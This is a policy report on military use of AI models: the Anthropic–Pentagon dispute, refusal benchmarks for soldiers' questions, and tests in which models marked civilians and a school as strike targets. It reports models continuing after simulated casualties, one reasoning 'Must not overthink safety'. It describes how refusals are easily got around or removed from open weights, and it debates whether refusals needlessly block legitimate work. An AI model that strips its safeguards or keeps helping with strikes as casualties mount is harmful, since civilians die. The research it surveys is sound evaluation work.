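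Some license conditions could complicate the exclusion. Meta requires anyone who redistributes Llama to include its license terms, which is arguably a restriction on distribution. The government has not pursued this argument against Meta, and doing so would have the odd result of treating a model whose license bans military use more strictly than one whose license does not.

The exclusion covers the published files but not everything people do with them. If an American engineer knowingly helped Chinese military intelligence install and fine-tune Llama, the help could require an export license, because US citizens and companies face separate limits on supporting such customers. A contractor that retrains a public model for a weapon and keeps the result private also can't rely on the exclusion for its own version. US rules therefore make it harder for a company like EdgeRunner to sell its model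 abroad than for a foreign army to download gpt-oss.

### Anthropic's two limits on Pentagon use

Unlike the developer of an open-weight model, Anthropic had a contract with the Pentagon. Their dispute shows how far contract terms can bind a customer that no longer wants them.

The Pentagon had been using Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work, since March 2025. By January 2026 the terms allowed offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection, but forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These facts come from Judge Rita Lin's ruling in one of Anthropic's lawsuits, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

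Anthropic's chief executive gave different reasons for the two limits in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He argued that surveillance law had fallen behind the technology. The government can already buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He accepted that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defense, but thought current models were too unreliable to control them and offered to work with the Pentagon on improving reliability.

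The Pentagon objected to a supplier setting such limits at all. In fall 2025, while discussing whether to add Claude to its GenAI.mil platform, it told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept these two. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. The department had a serious argument. Elected governments and the law normally decide how an army fights, and a general can't make plans that depend on a supplier that might object. The argument is less persuasive on surveillance, because Amodei's complaint there was that the law allows too much.

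On February 24 Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. Otherwise the department would label it a supply chain risk, which would exclude it from defense work, or would use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei replied that the threats contradicted each other, because one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential. At 3:47 p.m. on the day of the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth also barred defense contractors from doing any business with the company, even non-military work. OpenAI made its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours, according to Fortune's *Judge* (2026).

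The next day the United States began strikes on Iran. American forces used Claude in them, according to the Wall Street Journal, reportedly to assess intelligence, help identify targets and simulate battles. The president's ban gave the Pentagon six months to phase Claude out, so using it then did not violate the order. The reported uses probably did not break Anthropic's terms either, because those terms allowed intelligence analysis, and targeting support is not autonomous warfare as long as people decide what to attack.

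Anthropic could not have checked whether the Pentagon followed the two limits, because it could not see how the Pentagon used Claude. Lin found that the limits were "purely contractual" and that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. The system gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic had no access to the scores.

Claude's trained refusals could interrupt a military operation, which the contract's terms could not do by themselves, and those refusals counted against Anthropic in its other lawsuit. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the appeals court in Washington noted several occasions when built-in restrictions had stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. Lin had considered one such case, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and found it minor. The agency had been using the ordinary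 commercial model, and Anthropic had worked with it to fix the problem.

The two courts reached opposite results under different laws. On August 27, Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticizing its views, and had shown no real reason to expect sabotage. The government had first claimed that Anthropic had a back door into deployed models, then withdrew that claim and relied on a loss of trust. Fortune reports that its lawyers also argued that AI models are so large and opaque that the Pentagon can't inspect them as it would hardware. That difficulty is real, but Lin pointed out that it applies equally to other companies' models.

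On September 25 the appeals court upheld the separate label the Pentagon had imposed under a 2018 law on supply chain security. Two of the three judges found that the department had "ample support" for seeing a risk in Claude, and that it had acted because of a contract term it considered essential, not because of Anthropic's political views. As Stanciuc explains, the label bars the military and its contractors from using Claude. Lin's ruling protects Anthropic from the wider boycott but does not remove the label.

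The Pentagon has meanwhile finished replacing Claude. On October 5, the BBC reported that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products, according to the Korean news site iNews24. The change came more than a month late because so many systems depended on Claude. One was Maven Smart System, a data platform from the contractor Palantir, where Claude helped sort and analyze intelligence. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said the change had not affected operations (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). The Pentagon is a major Palantir customer, so he would be unlikely to say otherwise, but nobody has publicly reported a serious disruption.

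On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and it was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. A win would lift the label but not restore the two limits, since even Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose whichever supplier it likes.

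## How released models respond to military requests

A trained refusal works on any computer that runs the model and, unlike a license, doesn't need a court to enforce it. Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about how much refusals hinder military users. EdgeRunner AI, which had fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b for soldiers' laptops, found that some models refuse nearly every sensitive question a soldier might ask. The evaluation company Vals AI found that leading models usually agree to identify people and targets in drone and satellite images.

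### Soldiers' questions

*Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) tested 31 public models and three military ones on 221 questions. US Army veterans wrote the questions without help from AI, and the main author had served 20 years in the Special Forces. EdgeRunner wanted realistic, common questions that an AI model was likely to treat as unsafe, and has not published them. A plausible example is a soldier asking where insurgents tend to hide roadside bombs, which sounds alarming from a stranger but is ordinary preparation for a patrol.

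A program first searches each response for phrases such as "I can't". If it finds none, the response counts as an answer. If it finds one, another language model classifies the response. A refusal means the tested model declined for reasons of safety or policy. A deflection means it gave only generalities or changed the subject. Responses where the tested model lacked the information are classified separately. Blank responses, which probably come from a host's filters, form their own category.

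The company had tried using the judge alone, but the judge's safety training sometimes caused it to misinterpret its task when the content was alarming and mark a complete answer as a refusal. The phrase search fixes that problem but probably misses some deflections, since a model can change the subject without using any listed phrase. The scoring also ignores accuracy, so a wrong answer counts as much as a right one.

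The table shows some of the results. The rows don't add up to 100 percent where a model gave blank responses or lacked information.

| Model | Weights | Answered | Deflected | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | Public | 66.7% | 6.2% | 25.8% |
| Llama 4 Scout | Public | 54.3% | 3.0% | 42.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Public | 48.4% | 2.6% | 48.9% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | Hosted only | 39.2% | 12.8% | 45.1% |
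| Qwen 3 32B | Public | 28.5% | 6.8% | 64.6% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Public | 22.3% | 3.8% | 73.5% |
| MiniMax M2 | Public | 8.7% | 21.3% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | Hosted only | 4.2% | 0.6% | 95.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Public | 3.0% | 0.0% | 97.0% |
| EdgeRunner 20B | EdgeRunner's own | 3.0% | 0.3% | 96.7% |

Among the open-weight models, DeepSeek R1 answered the most questions, at two-thirds, and OpenAI's two gpt-oss models answered the fewest, at about 3 percent. GPT-5 Nano, a small hosted model from OpenAI, had the lowest rate overall, at 1.5 percent.

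Whether a model answered depended more on its developer than on whether its weights were public. Google's open-weight Gemma models answered between 38 and 48 percent of the questions, and its hosted Gemini models answered between 38 and 42 percent. OpenAI's open-weight and hosted models both refused most of them. These companies apparently didn't train their open-weight models to be much stricter or more lenient than their hosted ones.

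Refusals also don't match the licenses. Meta's license forbids military use of Llama 4, yet Llama 4 Scout answered more than half of the questions. OpenAI's license for gpt-oss has no military restriction, but the model refused almost all of them. A contractor that followed both licenses would have to give up Llama 4 Scout, the more helpful of the two.

Most surprisingly, EdgeRunner 20B answered only 3.0 percent of the requests, the same as OpenAI's original gpt-oss-20b, even after fine-tuning on 1.6 million military records. Military fine-tuning can therefore teach a model a great deal of doctrine without removing the refusals its original developer trained into it. Another of the company's models, based on Mistral Small 3.2, answered 63.7 percent, but FitzGerald and colleagues give no score for the original Mistral model, so fine-tuning may have had little to do with that result.

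The veterans looked for questions that models were likely to refuse, so these figures don't measure how often soldiers run into refusals in their daily work. The Army could measure that from the questions people ask CamoGPT. EdgeRunner also had three language models write 1,500 variations on the veterans' questions. Every model answered a larger share of these than of the originals, with gpt-oss-20b answering 20.7 percent and DeepSeek R1 86.7 percent. The ranking of the models hardly changed, so the benchmark is a good guide to which models refuse more.

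### Targets in images

Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026) describes three tests of whether models would do part of the work of an autonomous weapon. The tests covered 14 models from eight developers, according to EconoTimes' *AI Models Marked Civilians and Iran School as Military Targets in Tests* (2026). They included hosted models from Anthropic and OpenAI, Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

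For the first test, the researchers built a 3D scene of a fictional battlefield in eastern Ukraine, with trenches, villages, armored vehicles, soldiers, civilians, journalists and medics. They saved images from almost 200 camera positions. SecurityLab, a Russian news site, reports that the researchers then used AI to make the images look like real drone video. The models had to mark the military targets in each image.

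Every model tested marked targets at least some of the time. *You Can Trick Claude Into Drone Striking Civilians and Wounded Soldiers* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 marked at least one target in 71 percent of trials. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so in 36 percent and GPT-6 Astra in 6 percent. A model can agree to help and still find nothing to mark, so these aren't quite compliance rates. *AI models easily coaxed into identifying military targets, study finds* (Terrill, 2026) reports that about half of the models identify targets as soon as someone asks. Models often marked civilians, ambulances and surrendering soldiers along with the legitimate targets.

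The second test was a simulated survey flight. The model looked at images from an observer drone and reported whether it could see anyone. Each time it reported a person, a simulated strike followed, and the next image showed the dead and wounded. In one version, the model also chose where the drone should fly next. Most models continued after seeing casualties. In its reasoning about one such image, Kimi K3.1 Pro wrote that people were lying on the ground and added, "Must not overthink safety." In one run, GPT-6 Astra went through all 30 locations, even though a picture of the aftermath followed 20 of its reports.

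Claude Opus 5.5 was more likely to stop. SecurityLab describes a run in which it refused to continue after eight of its reports had led to strikes, whose victims included children, aid workers and a surrendering soldier. In one scenario, it eventually refused in about 90 percent of runs. The model readily marked targets in single images, but it often stopped once the run showed what its answers were used for. This is a real safeguard, though in the run described above it came too late to prevent the eight strikes.

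In the third test, models marked and ranked targets in real satellite images of Minab, in Iran, where an elementary school stands beside a military complex. An American strike hit the school on February 28, 2026, and killed more than 150 civilians, mostly children. The images were from 2024 and 2025, years after the school was fenced off from the complex, and the sharper ones showed children in a playground. Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school as a target in 22 of 32 trials (69 percent), and the older Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 6 percent. Three OpenAI models did not mark the school when the researchers asked directly, but did in 28 to 41 percent of trials when the task was presented differently.

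These results show that a newer model can be much worse than its predecessor at a task where mistakes kill people. They cover only one site and do not show whether an AI model helped choose the school in the real attack.

Vals AI found that the models rarely refused overall, and users could get past most refusals with little effort. It did not measure how accurately the models would find targets as part of a working weapon, whether their answers complied with the law of armed conflict, or how they would perform in real US military work. It also did not ask any model to decide on a strike, a request that models typically refuse.

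According to EconoTimes, general-purpose models were still too slow and too large for live targeting. The researchers worried more about users getting a model to label large amounts of battlefield video and then training a small targeting system on the labels. Labeling can take weeks and still be useful, so it suits a self-hosted model. The Russian drone team that Anthropic banned had trained its own image classifier on combat footage.

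No classifier blocked Vals AI's requests, even on hosted models. Anthropic had said in September that it had introduced new classifiers against surveillance and weapons development, but these may not have covered requests to mark objects in an image. After the study appeared, Anthropic said that the requests broke its rules and that it was developing more safeguards. OpenAI said it was working on changes to its models' training that would cover drones. Moonshot cannot add such safeguards to copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro that people have already downloaded.

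### Why the two studies differ

Much of the disagreement comes from what the researchers asked. EdgeRunner's veterans picked questions that a cautious model would refuse and asked them plainly. Vals AI gave models small, technical jobs whose purpose was less obvious. A request to draw boxes around vehicles looks much like ordinary computer vision work, such as counting cars in a parking lot. Developers have probably also trained their models on many more written requests about violence than on aerial photographs.

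The studies' results are consistent for OpenAI's models, which refused most in EdgeRunner's test and marked few targets in Vals AI's drone images. The results can't be compared more closely because the studies tested different generations of models. EdgeRunner's newest models included GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Opus, while Vals AI tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

Other tests also show that refusals depend heavily on the task. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions about the law of war, the rules of engagement and military ethics, including one on what limits an attack that will probably kill 15 civilians. The researchers had removed violent wording, and no model refused more than 1.7 percent of the questions. DeepSeek R1 refused seven. Even these figures may be too high, because any response other than A, B or C counted as a refusal.

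*WARBENCH*, which asks models to recommend a course of action in 136 battles based on real conflicts, lies in between. The three large open-weight models refused between 2.9 and 5.1 percent of the scenarios, and the three hosted models between 8.1 and 18.4 percent. Although the scenarios left out the names of countries, the hosted models refused every one based on the Arab-Israeli conflict, while no model refused any from the former Soviet Union, where the fighting was just as violent.

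Models refuse much more often when the request is plainly criminal. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) describes an experiment by Mavi, Găitan and Coronado, who gave eight models 322 requests for help breaking humanitarian law, for example by attacking civilians. Most of the models refused more than 90 percent of the requests.

| What the models had to do | Tasks | Share refused |
|---|---|---|
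| Help with plainly unlawful acts of war | 322 | Over 90% by most models |
| Answer soldiers' questions that seemed likely to trigger refusals | 221 | 26% to 98% |
| Recommend a course of action in a battle | 136 | 1% to 18% |
| Pick the correct military rule from three options | 519 | 0% to 1.7% |

Refusals mostly obstruct people who say openly what they want, such as a soldier with an urgent question or, possibly, an inexperienced member of an armed group. Engineers who build targeting systems are more dangerous users, but refusals obstruct them less because they break the work into small steps, few of which are obviously violent.

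### Whether military users need models that don't refuse

FitzGerald and colleagues argue that refusals are often harmful in military work because soldiers may need answers quickly while in danger. Soldiers' work is also violent by nature, and they have to understand how terrorists operate to defend against them. The Pentagon's leadership takes a similar view. Q Radio reported in February 2026 that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth expected AI companies to supply models without the guardrails in their commercial versions.

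The complaint is reasonable for questions about facts. If a bomb-disposal specialist asks how a device works, a refusal protects nobody, and the specialist may have to go ahead without help. Johns and colleagues make the same point and add that refusals, though rare, cluster in serious situations such as the handling of detainees. Their evidence for this clustering is thin because they recorded only 33 refusals in nearly 11,000 responses. FitzGerald and colleagues did not measure how often refusals delay soldiers or what happens afterward. EdgeRunner sells military models, so it benefits if buyers think ordinary ones are unusable.

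Targeting is different because a wrong answer can be worse than none. Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, argues that generative AI makes things up too often to be used for targeting, and says its accuracy is often around 50 percent. That figure can't hold for every task, but the Minab test gives the concern some support. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) argues that the US military has adopted language models much faster than anyone can test them for such work. If nobody knows how often a model mistakes a school for a barracks, a refusal at least returns the task to a person.

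There is also a humanitarian argument against refusing. Harvard's Belfer Center says AI could reduce mistaken attacks, and describes systems that pause an attack when they detect civilians or the symbols on protected buildings. A model that refuses to analyze any image of a possible target can't be used to spot a playground there.

Refusals are a crude way to make a model safe. Across all nine models in *WARBENCH*, those that refused more also tended to comply more with the law of war, probably because large models with extensive safety training do both. Small models for edge devices refused almost nothing and often recommended strikes on hospitals or civilian areas. *WARBENCH* therefore overstates the point when it argues that refusing has nothing to do with obeying the law, although Claude Opus 4.6 did refuse fewer scenarios than GPT-5.4 Pro (8.1 percent against 18.4) and gave lawful recommendations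 more often.

Compressing those small models to half a byte per weight lowered their legal compliance from over 30 percent to between 7.5 and 14.5 percent. Their tactical decisions also got worse, so the models may have lost general ability rather than a specific tendency to follow the law.

The best case for keeping refusals covers few requests. A model should decline to help with plainly unlawful attacks, and it should stop, as Claude Opus 5.5 often did, when its inputs show that its answers are getting civilians killed. It has little reason to refuse a medic's question about poison gas. Current models often do nearly the opposite, refusing a blunt question but marking people in an image when someone politely asks for boxes around them.

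A company that hosts its model can give soldiers a version with fewer refusals, as Anthropic did with Claude Gov, and keep the stricter version for everyone else. The developer of an open-weight model has to choose one set of refusals for all users, including both medics and militias. Strict refusals do little to hinder a well-equipped army, because engineers with access to the weights can remove most of them with only a small loss of performance. A version of EdgeRunner 20B altered in this way answered 69.5 percent of the veterans' questions and scored about 2 percent lower on average on other military tests. An armed group without engineers would have more trouble removing the refusals, at least until someone else published an altered copy.

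FitzGerald and colleagues consider even the altered model inadequate, since it still refused 29 percent of the questions. They want developers to build military models that never learn these refusals but keep other safeguards, such as those against harassment. They also say such models need state-of-the-art security to keep them out of the wrong hands, but a developer can't provide that security for a model anyone can download.

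## Testing for military capability before release

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, including tasks it would normally refuse. Engineers can remove most of an open-weight model's refusals, so a developer that tests only the version it is about to publish learns little about what an army could do with the model. The evaluation has to cover what the model could do after someone retrains it. The developer has to run the evaluation before release because it can't take the weights back afterward.

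### What to measure

The developer also has to compare the new model with those already public, because an army that can't get the new one will download an older one. The useful result is a difference:

*added capability = new model's score after fine-tuning − best public model's score after the same fine-tuning*

In one of Anthropic's tests from September 2026, for example, models read a week of a person's tweets and estimated where the person lived. Kimi K3's median error was 26.4 kilometers, compared with 31.0 for GLM-5.2, a Zhipu model that was already public when K3 came out. K3's added capability was therefore a 4.6-kilometer reduction in error, or about 15 percent. That would hardly matter to an army, since an estimate with either error is in roughly the right metropolitan area but not on the right street.

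However, Anthropic tested both models as released. K3 searched the web for only 57 percent of the people and GLM-5.2 for 87 percent, so K3 may have more room to improve with fine-tuning. If fine-tuning cut K3's error to 20 kilometers and GLM-5.2's to 28, the added capability would be 8 kilometers, but if it cut both to 22, there would be none. A developer would have to fine-tune both models to know which outcome is closer to the truth.

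The result also depends on who does the fine-tuning. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, proposes that before testing, developers describe the attacker they have in mind: its technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organization, infrastructure, money and time. Zhang wrote about cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, but the idea applies equally well to conventional military work. The same release could add a lot to one group's capability and nothing to another's. An armed group with two programmers and a few thousand dollars might only be able to download a copy that someone else had altered, while a state laboratory could spend a year and millions of dollars on retraining.

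### OpenAI's worst-case study

OpenAI did most of this before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. The company made gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models, as dangerous as it could in biology and cybersecurity, a process it calls malicious fine-tuning (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). Other developers had usually reported how often the released model refused unsafe requests.

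The imagined attacker was a skilled team that could collect its own training data and spend millions of dollars on computing, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. This description fits a state laboratory or a large contractor much better than an armed group.

The researchers used reinforcement learning, which has a model attempt many tasks and strengthens whatever led to success. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities. They then trained one version to solve biology problems using a web browser, and another to solve 264 puzzles from hacking contests.

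Wallace and colleagues compared the results with those of three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and of o3, which OpenAI hosts. The open-weight models served as a baseline for what attackers could already download. OpenAI had judged o3 below "High", the level in its safety rules at which a model could, for example, give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. If the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored below o3, it was presumably below that level too.

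In biology, the fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's tests and did worse on the others. On tests by SecureBio, an outside nonprofit, it roughly matched o3 and scored about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser. In cybersecurity, the extra training made little difference, and the model still scored below o3. No model could break into any of five simulated networks without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses that training on hacking doesn't fix, such as managing time badly or giving up on a promising approach.

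OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might slightly increase what attackers could do in biology but did not substantially advance the frontier. These findings contributed to its decision to release the model. All five lead researchers worked for OpenAI, which wanted to release the model, so SecureBio's tests are a useful outside check.

The gap of 3 to 5 points could be too large or too small. OpenAI did not fine-tune the rival models, so it probably underestimated what attackers could already get from them and overestimated what gpt-oss would add. But attackers might get more out of gpt-oss than OpenAI did. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small and their tools were simple, and that an attacker could teach the model material that OpenAI had removed from the model's original training data.

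No test can fully settle that second doubt. Zhang quotes machine learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons that current tests can show an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

A developer that looks only at how much capability its own model adds can also miss a gradual rise across successive models. If ten companies in turn each publish a model 4 points better than the last, each can truthfully say it added little, but attackers have gained 40 points. Wallace and colleagues therefore recommend also tracking the absolute level of capability.

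### What OpenAI left out

The study did not cover military planning, finding targets, guiding drones or coordinating swarms, so OpenAI published gpt-oss without public evidence of how well it would perform these tasks after military training. Some of these tasks didn't apply because gpt-oss handles only text and can't, for example, look for vehicles in a photograph. But it can write drone software, summarize intelligence and draft orders. EdgeRunner's military version of the smaller model doesn't provide that evidence, because the company left out the original model's scores.

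OpenAI's method would work for military tasks too, but the developer would have to build a model that was good at weapons work and then keep it from leaking. OpenAI accepted that risk in biology and did not release its fine-tuned models.

### Finding people

Anthropic's evaluations fill some of the gaps. The company compared Kimi K3 with four of its hosted models. Claude Sonnet 5 was the weakest overall, and Opus 5 was stronger. Anthropic ranks the class that includes the other two, Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview, above Opus.

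In the first test, models read simulated posts from WhatsApp, Telegram, Instagram and Facebook and had to work out which accounts belonged to the same person. They also sorted people into possible targets, close associates and bystanders. The 200 tasks were set in fictional protest movements in Mexico City and Kolkata. K3 linked accounts about as well as the best Claude models on easy and medium tasks, but fell behind on the hard ones, where people hid their identities more carefully. It matched Opus 5 and Mythos 5 at sorting people.

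Speed may matter more than accuracy in this kind of work. A typical task contained about 37,000 words, which would take an analyst two and a half hours just to read. Mythos Preview finished its assessment in about 11 minutes.

Next, models estimated where 6,000 photographs were taken, without searching the web or using the files' location data. Mythos Preview had the smallest median error, at 37 kilometers. In an earlier study, the best players of GeoGuessr, a game of guessing locations from street scenes, had a median error of 151 kilometers. The players saw different pictures and could look around, so the comparison is only approximate.

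K3's median error was 385 kilometers, about the same as Sonnet 5's. But K3 placed 16.7 percent of the photographs within one kilometer of the correct location, compared with 9.9 percent for Sonnet 5 and 18.0 percent for Opus 5. An intelligence service with thousands of photographs could use K3's accurate answers if it had another way to tell which ones were right.

The tweets came from 1,697 people, and the models could search the web. Every model did far better than always guessing New York City, which would give an error of 727 kilometers. Anthropic checked that the models had not memorized this public dataset. At least one model placed 135 people, or 8 percent, within a kilometer of home. Most of these people had revealed where they lived by mentioning a dormitory, a street or a local venue, and Anthropic thinks 23 were lucky guesses.

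### Writing software for drones

In the other three tests, the models wrote flight software for a small simulated drone. A model ran a test flight, studied what had gone wrong, changed its code and tried again, usually 12 times. In the guidance test, the drone had to hit a vehicle already marked in the first camera image. In the payload test, it had to find a target and drop weights on it. Anthropic counted flights whose median miss was within five meters.

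| Test | Kimi K3 | Sonnet 5 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs: median error | 385 km | 384 km | 181 km | 47 km | 37 km |
| Photographs: within 1 km | 16.7% | 9.9% | 18.0% | 23.1% | 23.7% |
| Tweets: median error | 26.4 km | 31.3 km | 21.7 km | 20.9 km | 20.1 km |
| Guidance: hits on a parked, brightly colored car | 15% | 5% | 80% | 53% | 70% |
| Guidance: hits on a moving car | 1.6% | 0% | 47% | 17% | 20% |
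| Guidance: hits across all nine settings | 1.6% | 0.7% | 20% | 10% | 13% |
| Payload: within 5 m of a still target | 83% | 92% | Nearly all | Nearly all | 92% |
| Payload: within 5 m of a slowly moving target | 53% | Under half | 76% | 69% | 77% |
| Payload: within 5 m of a camouflaged, zigzagging car | Almost none | Almost none | 44% | 30% | 53% |

K3 was poor at guidance. It hit the target in about nine of 540 launches (1.6 percent), and nearly all of those hits were on the parked car, the easiest target. It hit that car only about six more times in 60 launches than Sonnet 5 did, which could be luck. No model could reliably hit a camouflaged or evading vehicle.

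K3 did better at dropping payloads, where it beat Sonnet 5 on slowly moving targets. In gusting wind, K3 almost never succeeded, and even Opus 5 succeeded only 28 percent of the time.

The navigation test measured how close a drone came to its destination when an opponent might be interfering with GPS. Every model except Sonnet 5 could fly the route with a clean signal. When the signal was blocked or false, K3 kept relying on it and ended up more than 100 meters away. Opus 5 usually finished 15 to 20 meters away when GPS was blocked, but no model could handle the most difficult false signals.

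K3 was therefore much closer to the best hosted models at finding people than at writing weapons software.

### How far to trust these results

Real weather, cameras and hardware could make all of the drone software perform worse. Anthropic's simulated images are much simpler than real ones. In some ways, though, the simulation was harder than real conditions, because camouflage hides a vehicle better in the simulation and real drones often have better cameras.

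However, the models worked without internet access, ready-made solutions or human help. A real team would have all three, so Anthropic regards the scores as a minimum. Anthropic also did not fine-tune K3, so, unlike OpenAI's, these are not worst-case results.

Anthropic also didn't measure how much the models add to what people can do. Researchers could measure this by giving two groups of engineers the same drone task, letting only one group use the model, and comparing the results. If K3 writes mediocre guidance code, it might save an experienced team a week but still leave beginners with a drone that doesn't work.

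Anthropic mostly compared K3 with Claude, which shows how far open-weight models lag behind hosted ones. Judging what K3's release added would require scores for other open-weight models on the same tasks, as in the GLM-5.2 example. Anthropic published these results in September, after K3's weights were out, so they could not have informed Moonshot's decision to release them.

Anthropic sells access to hosted models, and it used the results to argue for safeguards that only a host can run. But it doesn't want open-weight models banned outright, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026). Its figures also don't overstate the danger from competitors' models, because its own models did best on every weapons task. Outsiders could run similar tests on photographs and tweets, since Anthropic took both from public datasets.

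### What the government tests of Kimi K3 could change

Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested Kimi K3 before its weights were public. Moonshot had released it as a hosted model on July 16, 2026, and planned to publish the weights by July 27. The two government bodies released *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on July 23.

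The assessment covered only hacking. Hacking has some military relevance, since Chinese military buyers have asked for DeepSeek systems that practice cyberattacks, but the assessment did not test anything related to targeting or drones. CAISI's earlier evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking covered cyber skills, software engineering, science and mathematics, and it also included no military tasks.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US hosted models |
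|---|---|---|---|
| Score for exploiting 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Average progress through a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | Step 11 | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |

K3 scored 8 points higher and completed 6 more steps than the best model already public. In one of ten attempts it completed the whole network attack, which the agencies estimate would take a human expert about 20 hours. The simulated network had no active defenders and was built with a way through. Still, a year earlier OpenAI's fine-tuned gpt-oss had not broken into any of OpenAI's simulated networks without hints. The two sets of networks differ, but open-weight models could clearly do more without special training than they could a year before.

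The agencies could not test the worst case because they were using Moonshot's hosted version, and the hosting arrangement limited them to a selection of tests. Outsiders can't fine-tune a model until they have the weights, so unless the developer shares them early, outside tests before release will underestimate what attackers can do. UK AISI planned to test K3 again once Moonshot had published it.

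K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to write exploits or attack the network. Stronger safeguards would mainly have made a difference on Moonshot's hosted service, since people who host a model themselves can get around its safeguards, as CAISI notes in its assessment of GLM-5.2.

Moonshot published the weights anyway, TechInformed reports. Neither agency had authority over a Chinese company, and their findings appeared only four days before the planned release date. A test can change a release only if the developer is willing to act on the results or someone can force it to.

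The findings are more useful to people who have to prepare for attacks. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the British institute estimates that open-weight models are four to seven months behind hosted ones in cyber ability, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025. When a hosted model becomes capable of a new kind of attack, a bank can use that estimate to decide how quickly to fix its systems. Armies could use a similar estimate for drone guidance, but nobody has published one.

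On June 12, the US Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's hosted Mythos and Fable models, which forced Anthropic to withdraw them from the public, according to Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reports that two weeks later, OpenAI limited a new model to a small group of customers at the administration's request, and Anthropic got permission for a limited release of its strongest cybersecurity model. Once people had downloaded K3, officials could not have forced its withdrawal in the same way, even if Moonshot had been an American company.

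### Executive Order 14409

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), doesn't mention open weights and requires nothing of developers that publish open-weight models. President Trump signed it on June 2, 2026, and its text appears in the Federal Register.

The order gave agencies 60 days to create a classified process for testing models' advanced cyber capabilities, which the director of the National Security Agency would use to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". In the same period, agencies had to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to such models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order expressly does not authorize compulsory licensing or approval of new models. It also sets no test for conventional weapons, targeting or military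 planning.

The resulting framework goes further by leaving out open-weight models. People briefed on it told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that it defines a covered model as closed-source, and that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after release. In August, officials told companies that they were considering whether to include open-weight models (Mitchell, 2026, *SCOOP*). The government had not published the framework by October 13 (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*), so outsiders can't easily tell whether it still excludes open-weight models.

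This arrangement puts the effort in an odd place. Review before release matters most for open-weight models, and the framework skips them.

The omission has practical reasons. The framework covers only state-of-the-art models, and the strongest open-weight models are somewhat behind and mostly Chinese. A source quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) pointed out that companies join to stay on good terms with the US government, which China doesn't care about. Including open-weight models would therefore mainly affect American developers, though it would still give the government an early look at the next gpt-oss.

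The framework is officially voluntary. Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress analysis, calls it a de facto licensing system because the June export controls showed what could happen to a company that didn't cooperate. The Center is a left-leaning think tank that often criticizes the administration, but OpenAI did hold back its model two weeks after the government acted against Anthropic.

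### Thresholds in developers' own rules

Without a legal requirement, any limit has to come from the developers. Many have published frontier safety policies, which name dangerous capabilities and commit the company to extra safeguards, or to withholding a model, if tests show the model has reached a certain level of those capabilities. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with such policies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu were not among them.

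Zhang found that nearly all of the policies published by April 2026 set thresholds for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

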